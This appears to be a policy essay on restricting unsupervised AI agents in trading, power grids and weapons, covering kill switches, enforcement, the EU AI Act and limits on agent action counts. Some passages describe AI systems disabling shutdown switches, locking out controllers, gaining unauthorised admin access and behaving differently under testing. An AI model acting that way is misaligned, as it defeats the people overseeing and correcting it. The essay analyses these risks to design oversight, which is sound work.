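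Developers can already turn off their own models, so attackers who took over a developer's administrative accounts could do much of the damage today that they could do with a kill switch. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would disable or slow its own systems, as DW explains, so the government would not be able to shut them down remotely. But the law could still add some risk, because a fast, well-tested command that stops everything is easier to misuse than a slow process involving many staff.

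The objection is stronger against switches built into chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital licence. These chips could stop or slow copies of a model that its developer doesn't control, which no other switch does well. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, argues that software measures alone are not enough and that hardware controls are necessary. But the paper warns that criminals could target a badly implemented mechanism, as Slashdot reported. A failure of the licensing service could also stop many harmless systems at once.

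Requiring shared keys would guard against abuse by officials and make an attack harder. Sastry and colleagues proposed a similar rule for risky training runs and compared it to the permissive action links that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, according to PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*. Such a rule suits a command that turns off a whole model better than one that pauses a single agent.

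Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how often a switch would be useful. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of triggering the $2 billion shutdown from the earlier example, for an expected cost of $20 million a year. In a real emergency, the switch would prevent $50 billion in harm at a cost of $2 billion. It would be worth having if the annual chance of such an emergency were more than about one in 2,400. But attackers would choose the worst possible moment, and if that made the shutdown they triggered ten times as costly, the chance of an emergency would have to be more than one in 240.

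An attacker, or the agent itself, could also disable the switch. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its controllers. They dismiss such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. A switch should therefore run on separate computers, with accounts the agent cannot see or change.

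## What would a ban cost in efficiency and competitiveness?

Automation has made share trading cheaper and power cuts shorter. But nearly all the measured gains come from fixed automation, which a ban on unsupervised agents would not affect. Researchers have only begun to measure what agents add. The largest loss from a ban would probably be in weapons, because jamming can defeat a drone that needs a human pilot.

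### Trading: most of the gains came from simple programs

Anyone who buys a share and sells it straight away loses the spread between the two prices. In early 2003, the New York Stock Exchange started automatically publishing each new best price, which clerks had previously typed in. Trading algorithms could then react sooner, so people used them more. The exchange switched a few stocks at first and the rest over about four months, which let economists compare stocks that had switched with those that hadn't.

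Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this natural experiment in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large stocks. For the largest, the cost of trading at the quoted price fell by roughly a tenth, or about half a basis point (0.005%), which saved about 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Programs could quickly withdraw outdated prices, so the traders who posted prices lost less to better-informed traders and could offer better terms. The effect on smaller stocks was unclear.

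Speed also costs other investors money. Suppose the price of a share index jumps in Chicago. For an instant, sellers in London are still offering shares at the old price, and the fastest trading firms race to buy before the sellers can cancel. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders called the idea that this is widespread "a myth". *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) tested that claim using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, which included the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out.

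Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 trading races a day in the average large stock. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, for a prize averaging about £2. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. The races cost other investors about 0.42 basis points of the value traded, or 42 pence on £10,000. The researchers estimated the worldwide cost at about $5 billion a year, although they extrapolated that figure from a single exchange. They also calculated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and filling them together at one price.

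They still think electronic trading has lowered costs overall. Investors gained a lot when programs replaced clerks, but very little when those programs later became a few microseconds faster. However, both studies concern fixed automation, so neither shows what investors would lose if agents had to be supervised.

### Do trading agents make markets work better?

Aldridge and colleagues see "substantial potential" for agents to improve efficiency and make trading easier. The experiments published in 2026 give that claim mixed support.

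Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were agents built on language models. The price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. The researchers then showed every agent the same false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time.

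Random traders are easy to beat, and the simulation gave the agents a signal of the true value that real traders have to work out. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether agents would improve on today's mix of people and algorithms. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar decisions, even after allowing for their shared response to the gap between price and value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds in real trading, using several suppliers would protect a market less than regulators might hope.

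*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeats a 1962 experiment in which people playing buyers and sellers soon settled near the competitive price. Language models never fully converged on that price, and in every round their prices varied more than people's. This also weakens some of the evidence for collusion, since agents could reach prices above the competitive level simply by trading badly.

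Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the largest record of agents in live use in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They built the two platforms they studied, so they had little to gain from the unflattering results. On the first platform, 3,505 accounts traded joke cryptocurrencies with real money for three weeks. Only 16% made a profit, although high fees made that difficult. Nearly 45% of the active accounts bought the same token within an hour.

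Agents on the second platform mostly traded pretend money at real prices. They made money on 41% of their completed trades over four days in August, compared with 50% for small investors on the same exchange. They typically borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. Some versions of their instructions told them to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position, but the agents that did the calculation took positions just as large. Barton and colleagues concluded that software has to enforce risk limits when an agent places an order, because instructions don't work.

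A ban would have cost these agents' owners little and might have saved them money. Professional firms may have much better agents, but they have good commercial reasons not to publish their results. Traders' profits are also a poor measure of what everyone else would lose from a ban, because those profits can come at other investors' expense. If a rule required a person to approve each new strategy and its limits but let fixed programs place the orders, markets would keep the narrower spreads that Hendershott and colleagues measured.

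### Power grids: the cost of waiting for an engineer

Some electricity companies use switches that find a fault on a local line, isolate it and reconnect the customers on either side. In a 2014 report on five US utilities, the Department of Energy found that these switches cut the number of customers who lost power in a fault by up to 45%, and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51%. Fully automatic switching usually saved more time than switching that an operator had to start and check.

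The difference would be greatest in a storm. Suppose 20 lines fail together, and switching could restore 1,000 customers on each. If automatic switches take one minute, those customers lose 20,000 minutes of power in total. If one engineer has to approve each operation and spends three minutes on it, the last group waits an hour, and customers wait 31.5 minutes on average and lose 630,000 minutes in total.

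Fast automation can also save money. The Hornsdale battery in South Australia, which opened in 2017, responds to changes in grid frequency within a fraction of a second. Aurecon, a consultancy working for the battery's owner, Neoen, estimated that the battery cut electricity market costs by about A$116 million in 2019, largely by adding competition to a market where a few gas plants had been able to charge high prices. A slower competitor would also have produced some of that saving.

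These gains also come largely from fixed automation. The best evidence on learning systems comes from outside the grid. In 2018, Google let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres, after staff had found it laborious to carry out the system's recommendations by hand. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Separate software checked every action against limits the operators had set, and the operators could take back control at any time. The figures are Google's own, and a cooling failure in a data centre does less harm than a city blackout. A ban on unsupervised agents would still allow this arrangement, because people were watching the system and could intervene.

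Nobody appears to have published a measured saving from a language-model agent running part of a real grid. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes such agents as still at an early stage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) is optimistic about their uses, but warns that an agent that overlooks the possible effects of a line failure could damage equipment or cause a blackout. For now, requiring engineers to approve an agent's slower decisions would mostly mean giving up savings that companies hope for but haven't yet shown.

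### Weapons: jamming makes human control expensive

Jamming often cuts a pilot's radio link to a small attack drone in the last few hundred metres before the target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar reported that self-guiding drones hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for manually controlled drones. At the middle of those ranges, an army would need about seven manually controlled drones for each hit, but only one or two self-guiding drones.

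Drone makers and the officers who want the technology stand to gain from such figures, and nobody has tested both kinds of drone under controlled conditions. Even if the figures are right, they support a narrower claim than opponents of a ban usually make, because most of these drones guide themselves only after a pilot has chosen the target. A law that required a person to choose the target would preserve most of the improvement.

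Both armies also fly drones that pilots control through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

A ban would still have real military disadvantages. It would rule out drones that fly beyond radio range and search for targets. It would also limit the number of attacks by the number of trained pilots, when one soldier might otherwise launch ten drones and leave. That limit would most hurt a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy, such as Ukraine. The argument that autonomous weapons are needed for their speed applies mainly to missile defence, which a ban could exempt.

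### Would the activity move abroad?

The British government used a version of this argument in September 2026, when it rejected the proposed amendments on emergency shutdown. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The government wants to attract AI companies, so it has a reason to avoid powers that might deter them. It also said it was considering targeted measures for the most significant risks.

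Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants AI development to slow down, has no such commercial interest, but he agrees that Britain can do little alone. He said that even with a switch, Britain would be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US" (Hale, 2026). He thinks having switches is better than not having them, but would rather British politicians pressed Washington for stricter rules.

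Both arguments concern who develops powerful models, and they are much weaker against a rule on how people use them. Britain can keep unsafe cars off its roads even though it can't stop other countries from building them. It could likewise require an engineer in Britain to approve an agent's decision to cut off customers' electricity, wherever the model was developed.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 partly on the grounds that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it would have had to comply with the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that companies couldn't avoid it by moving away because it covered any company doing business in California.

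Trading is the easiest of the three activities to move abroad, while power grids can't move at all. The economist Steven Umlauf reported in 1993 that about 60% of trading in Sweden's most popular shares moved to London after the country doubled its tax on share trading in 1986. Britain's tax on share purchases has been harder to avoid because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer is. A rule on trading agents would also be harder to avoid if it applied to every order that reached an exchange, instead of only to firms with an office in the country.

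### The American position

The Associated Press reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he regards as critical for global competition and an engine of the US stock market. He prefers "self-policing", and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. Those companies would bear most of the cost of binding rules, and Trump has a political interest in keeping share prices up because his supporters own shares. He also has voters to consider, and 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll that month thought AI was developing too fast.

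The competition he describes is mainly over who builds the most capable models. Requiring supervision in a few uses wouldn't hold back their development, though AI companies would lose some customers.

A serious accident can also damage an industry more than a rule would have. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding details of the accident. General Motors gave up on the taxis at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Knight Capital also lost its independence within months of its 45-minute trading accident.

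However, Cruise's rival Waymo also ran cars without human drivers, and it kept operating and expanded. So the Cruise case is at least as good an argument for strict safety standards and honest reporting as for compulsory supervision.

### Would foreign buyers avoid a US-held switch?

CyberScoop's opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act suggests that foreign governments would not want American agents whose makers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. The article adds that Europe is already developing alternatives because it fears that Washington could turn off American technology.

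That fear exists, but some of the people who publicise it also profit from it. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost argues that dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. He runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with American ones. ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American email and storage, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. The survey was about cloud services, so it doesn't show how many customers would refuse an American agent.

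Buyers don't always act on such worries. In March 2025, the chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted supporting the purchase of American F-35 fighters, because the US could disable them by withholding spare parts. Seven months later, Denmark announced it would buy 16 more. Few other planes could do the same job. American AI companies may likewise keep customers as long as their models are clearly better.

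The US government can already cut foreigners off without a new law, as its export order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. A law that specified when an official could order a shutdown, and let customers appeal, might even reassure some buyers, but the AI Kill Switch Act lets only the company appeal. The objection applies to a switch that Washington controls, not to a ban on unsupervised agents or a switch that a foreign utility controls itself.

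### Why each side arms

The competitive argument is hardest to answer for weapons, because one army's restraint can benefit its enemy. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B arms |
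|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

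Verification can change the result. Let d be the chance that inspectors discover secret arming early enough for the other side to catch up. A country that cheats then gets 1 with probability d and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3d. If d is above one-third, that average is less than the 3 each country gets when both comply, so neither gains by cheating on a partner that complies.

Verification still doesn't guarantee restraint. If d is two-thirds, a country that cheats gets 2 on average. Its victim gets 1 if it catches up and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.67, when arming from the start would have given it 1. So a country that is sure its rival will cheat is still better off arming. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the country thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will hold back too.

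For autonomous weapons, the chance of detecting a violation is probably low, because piloted and autonomous drones can look alike and an army could load different software after passing an inspection. Investigators in Ukraine have learned a good deal from wreckage, but only after the weapons were used.

The game also assumes that the weapons work. If autonomous weapons often hit their own side's troops or started fights that nobody wanted, arming alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, even without inspectors. This is plausible, since armies have their own reasons to want weapons they can control, but the reported success of self-guided drones in Ukraine is evidence against it.

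Trading and power grids don't fit this game well. If France let an unsupervised agent run its grid, Germany could keep its engineers in charge without becoming weaker. It might miss out on some savings, and a French accident could spread across the border, but neither would give Germany a reason to copy France. Governments can therefore restrict agents in those two domains without waiting for a treaty.

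### How far does the ban on blinding lasers carry?

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments escaped this trap in October 1995, when they agreed to a protocol banning blinding laser weapons. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for export, and the US was developing its own. The Pentagon announced only weeks before the agreement that it would give up such weapons. No army has used them widely since.

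The protocol succeeded partly because it was narrow. It left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and damaging equipment, and it didn't forbid accidental blinding. The Red Cross proposal would likewise ban some autonomous weapons and only restrict others.

Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because soldiers could already stop an enemy with a rifle, but they have no good substitute for a drone that works under jamming and needs fewer pilots. Autonomy may also be just a software setting on a drone that an army already owns, while a blinding laser is a distinct device. The timing differs too, since Russia and Ukraine have reportedly both already tried autonomous drones in war.

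An older ban may be a better guide. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which were then too hard to steer to be of much use as bombers. When they tried to renew it in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had begun to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia refused to sign. Bombing from the air was common within a decade. The blinding-laser protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before it spreads, but it gives little reason to expect them to give up one they think could win a war.

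### Would a ban disarm the defenders?

Attackers who use agents to break into networks will ignore a ban, and defenders who obey it could be too slow to stop them. The security company CrowdStrike reported that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 51 seconds, which is too short for a manager to study an alert and approve a response. CrowdStrike has an interest in raising this concern because it sells automated defences, but the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents also supports it.

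Agents can also fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

Defensive software can also cause disasters, though. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update followed fixed instructions rather than making its own decisions, and it spread so widely because many organisations had given one company's software deep access to their machines. A defensive agent would need similar access, and an attacker who manipulated it could use it to attack its owner.

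A narrow ban on agents that trade, fire weapons or control power lines would leave most cyber defence unaffected. Agents could still disconnect an infected office laptop or suspend a stolen login, and staff can reverse either step in minutes. An agent that strikes back at the computers behind an attack is far more dangerous, because those computers often belong to other victims.

A ban conflicts most sharply with cyberdefence inside a grid's control network. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers remotely while operators watched on their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power, and engineers had to drive to the substations to restore it by hand. An agent with permission to block suspicious commands might have stopped much of this within seconds. It would not have needed permission to operate breakers itself,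 so a ban could let defensive agents block commands without a person's approval but forbid them to issue any. But an agent could block a genuine command in an emergency, so engineers would need a way to overrule it that attackers couldn't use.

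## How could a restriction be written and enforced?

A ban on unsupervised agents would have to stop a language-model agent from dispatching power stations by itself but still allow the relay that protects a transformer. Both act without a person, and either could contribute to a blackout. Legislators could try to distinguish them by technology, autonomy, action or consequence, but each test has a problem.

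| What the law restricts | Catches the relay? | Catches the agent? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: systems that use a trained AI model | No | Yes | It also catches trained models that can do little harm |
| Autonomy: systems that act without a person's approval | Yes | Yes | It would outlaw most grid protection |
| Action: sending new output targets to power stations | No | Yes | It also catches the fixed program that does this every few seconds |
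| Consequence: systems that could kill many people or cause $500 million in damage | Yes | Yes | Someone has to predict the damage |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 first sets its scope by type of technology. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which leaves out an ordinary relay without naming it.

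California's vetoed SB 1047 defined one "critical harm" partly by its consequences, as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami quotes this passage in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). A definition based on consequences suits penalties, which come after an accident, but is less useful in a ban, because an engineer needs to know whether she may switch a system on before she does so.

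A workable ban would probably have to apply only to AI agents, list the actions they may not take alone, and define what counts as supervision.

### Counting an agent's steps

Osogami proposed regulating autonomy by limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. The aim was to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes, but a regulator could apply the same method to smaller disasters.

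Osogami calls a sequence of an agent's actions "acceptable" if its risk of catastrophe is low, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. A sequence of T actions becomes acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the state of the world when the agent starts. For example, agents could take 100 actions in a row after enough safe runs of 99.

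The reasoning assumes that the risks of two sequences never differ by more than the distance d between them. Let g(z) be the unknown risk of a sequence z, measured so that z is acceptable if g(z) is zero or less. If a known sequence has a risk of −ε or less, any sequence within a distance ε of it has a risk of zero or less, and so is acceptable.

In the simplest version, d is the difference in length and ε is 1. But any two sequences of the same length are then at zero distance, so the assumption implies that a hundred web searches are as risky as a hundred commands to circuit breakers. Osogami partly avoids this problem by giving each type of agent its own list of permitted actions and its own limit.

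Osogami prefers counting an agent's actions to measuring computing power, as many existing rules do. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computing they do during a task, after training. Regulators would struggle to measure this computing, because an agent can store its results for later or pass them to another agent, which makes it unclear where one run ends. Actions are easier to measure, because developers decide which ones an agent can take and the agent's software can count them. Osogami would keep computing thresholds as one part of a wider system.

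The evidence this proposal requires would be hard to gather. An agent with 20 possible commands has 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions and about 10 trillion of ten, so nobody could test them all. If each extra action required a month of safe operation, going from 10 actions to 100 would take seven and a half years. This slow pace is partly intentional, because Osogami wants to slow the growth of autonomy.

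A more serious weakness is that one step may be enough to do harm. The proposal assumes that no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe from a safe starting point. Osogami accepts that some actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, are catastrophic by themselves, and would deny agents access to them. But in trading, power grids and weapons, people often worry about a single order, breaker command or strike. A limit of one action would still allow it, so the limit would have to be zero, which amounts to requiring human approval.

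Developers could also get around a limit by defining an action broadly. An agent might write a script containing a thousand commands and run it as one action. Many agents could also share the work. With a limit of 50 actions each, 700 agents could take 35,000 in total. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

### What the EU AI Act covers

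The EU AI Act is the main existing model for a law on high-stakes AI. It regulates some agents in critical infrastructure but does not ban them. It prohibits practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. Two more prohibitions, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. None of the prohibitions concerns agents that trade, run grids or fire weapons.

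The Act places stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions at once to qualify.

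It is unclear whether an agent that dispatches power stations would count as a safety component under the AI Act. The amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* suggests that it would, because it includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, and a grid cannot function without dispatch. The Act could therefore cover a trained model that protects an electrical transformer but not the agent running the whole grid, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of a ban want.

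The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but not trading. It also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from its scope. The Act might therefore impose its high-risk duties on a grid agent but not on a trading agent or an armed drone.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires approval of each action, so a human on the loop could be enough. EU legislators did write an approval rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but they chose not to write one for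 electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delayed the high-risk duties. The start date for stand-alone systems, which would include a grid agent, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Most of these are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility that installed an agent in mid-2027 might avoid the duties for years. That would depend largely on whether regulators treated a new underlying model as a significant change.

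### Testing a one-sentence ban

The following rule is only an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it:

> No one may let an AI agent place a market order, disconnect electricity customers or attack a target unless a named person, with the time, information and authority to refuse, has approved that action.

For a trading agent, this rule is too broad, because nobody could usefully approve every order in a large sale. It is also too narrow, because it doesn't mention cancelling orders, and buyers suddenly withdrawing caused much of the damage in the Flash Crash. An agent could also evade the rule by writing a simple trading program to place the orders and then rewriting it every minute. A better version would let a person approve a strategy and its limits, and would require approval for any change to a trading program.

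On a power grid, the rule would stop an agent from cutting off an industrial estate without approval, and it would not apply to relays. But it wouldn't stop an agent from dispatching power stations, since that isn't on the list. An agent could also pause 100,000 electric-car chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each, which would remove 700 megawatts of demand without disconnecting any customers. Legislators could add a general limit on how many megawatts an agent may shift without approval. They would also need an exception for emergencies in which the engineer doesn't answer and cutting off one district would keep the power on in the others.

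An army could claim that launching a drone counted as approving every attack it made, so the rule would have to require approval of each target. To stop manufacturers from arguing that a drone isn't an AI agent, the weapons part of the rule could cover any weapon that selects and attacks targets, whatever software it uses, with an exemption for missile defence.

Companies could also try to avoid a restriction by relabeling their systems. A utility might call its agent "decision support" and have an employee click to accept whatever it suggests. The EU's approach deals with this fairly well. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because only its intended purpose counts, according to Cuatrecasas. But the developer states that purpose, and could sell a general assistant with instructions not to use it for grid safety. Under the Act, a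 utility that used it for grid safety anyway would take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The illustrative rule is more vulnerable to a supervisor in name only, because approval makes an otherwise illegal action legal. A court could decide afterwards whether the supervisor had enough time and information, but an inspector needs something to measure beforehand. The law could cap approvals per hour and require regular tests of whether supervisors reject planted harmful proposals.

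### Finding and identifying agents

Regulators can't enforce a rule on agents they don't know about. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the US House in September 2026, is mainly meant to solve that problem. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for discovering and controlling agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would help organisations keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and revoke their access at any moment.

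NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Supporters include Infoblox and GoDaddy, whose businesses depend on the internet's domain name system. Infoblox praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system.

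IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that Gottheimer said the bill would put "a driver's license on every AI agent". A number plate is a closer comparison, because an agent wouldn't have to pass a test or be supervised. Lawler contrasted the bill with attempts to slow AI down, saying that "a pause is not a safeguard". He has a point about enforcement, since a ban would also need an inventory of agents.

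An inventory could still miss some agents. As Reed and colleagues point out, an agent may recruit other AI systems, including untrustworthy ones, and the inventory might show only the first agent. Agents can also pass as something else. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent had broken the rules on how software identifies itself to Amazon's website, according to the National Law Review.

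Agents are easier to identify on exchanges and power grids because these already control who can connect. An exchange could reject any order that lacked a marker showing whether an agent had chosen it. A firm could mark an order falsely, but its broker and the exchange would both have a record of the false marker.

### Logs, audits and inspections

A useful log would record what an agent proposed, what the supervisor saw, what she decided and how long she took. If it showed that one person had approved 600 requests in an hour and refused none, an inspector would have good evidence that the supervision existed in name only. A dishonest company could program random delays into automatic approvals, so inspectors would also need to watch supervisors at work and plant harmful proposals without warning.

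They should also compare the log with records the company can't alter. An exchange has its own list of a firm's orders, and neighbouring grid operators measure the power crossing their borders. An agent's order with no matching approval in the log would suggest a violation. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

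Some US proposals would rely on private auditors. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. These auditors would examine the companies that build models, not the utilities or trading firms that decide what their agents are connected to. An auditor who depends on a company for fees may also be reluctant to criticise it, which is a reason for the regulator to choose the auditor.

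Annual audits may come too late. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing what firms did is no longer an effective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously, and that regulators need to become more active. For the most dangerous uses, a regulator could have live access to the logs.

Like damages, fines have to be higher when violators often aren't caught. If a company saves $2 million a year by not employing real supervisors and has a 10% chance of being caught each year, the fine must exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable. A small firm couldn't pay that, so losing its access to the exchange or the grid would be a stronger threat.

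### A weapon with a hidden setting

Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. Autonomy is much harder to inspect, because an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in a software setting.

Inspectors could read a drone's software, but few armies would let them, since an enemy could use what the inspectors learned to jam or deceive the drone. Inspectors could instead take a digital fingerprint of an approved version and check that the software on each drone matched. That would show only what was on the drone that day, and its crew could load another version in minutes. An army may also have hundreds of thousands of cheap drones and update their software often.

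Engineers could build a drone whose warhead arms only after a signal from the pilot, using a circuit that software can't bypass. The circuit would be easier to inspect than software, but an army could rewire it once the inspectors had left. The army would have a strong reason to do so, because an enemy could jam the pilot's signal and keep the warhead from arming.

Another approach is to investigate attacks after they happen. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's commands, with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later changes. Investigators could ask to see the record of a suspicious strike. An army could refuse or blame jamming for a missing record, but repeated gaps would be hard to explain.

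### A ban, a licence or a hard limit?

Legislators could also require a licence for each agent, or set hard limits on what any system may do.

| | Ban on unsupervised actions | Licensing | Hard action limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the law define an AI agent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What inspectors check | Whether supervision is real | Test results, and whether the agent has changed since | Whether the limit blocks a forbidden action |
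| Easiest way to evade it | A supervisor who approves everything | Replacing the model after approval | Splitting one large action into many small ones |
| Harm nobody foresaw | A good supervisor might notice it | Tests would probably miss it | The limit would probably miss it |
| Armed drones | Very hard to verify | Works only within one country's armed forces | An army can reprogram the limit |

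Osogami's proposal would work as a licensing scheme. A developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent can take, how many it may take alone, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. This would force developers to think about an agent's powers before connecting it to anything. However, an agent may recognise a test and behave differently in real use. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

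Hard limits avoid the need to define an AI agent. A broker's pre-trade limits apply equally to people, simple programs and AI agents, so a firm gains nothing by relabelling its agent. A utility could install a gateway that rejects any command to cut off more than 50 megawatts without an engineer's digital signature, while leaving protection relays to work separately. An inspector could test the gateway in an afternoon by sending it a forbidden command. The gateway wouldn't stop ten separate commands of 40 megawatts unless it also kept a running total, and it wouldn't have data on what agents at other companies were doing.

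A ban on AI agents is easiest to enforce when it makes no exception for supervised ones. If the law bars every agent from connecting to a grid's control network, inspectors only have to look for a connection, whereas an exception for supervised agents would require them to judge whether a person was paying attention. A legislature could therefore forbid agents from connecting directly to systems that carry out the few actions hardest to undo, and rely on licences and hard limits for the rest.
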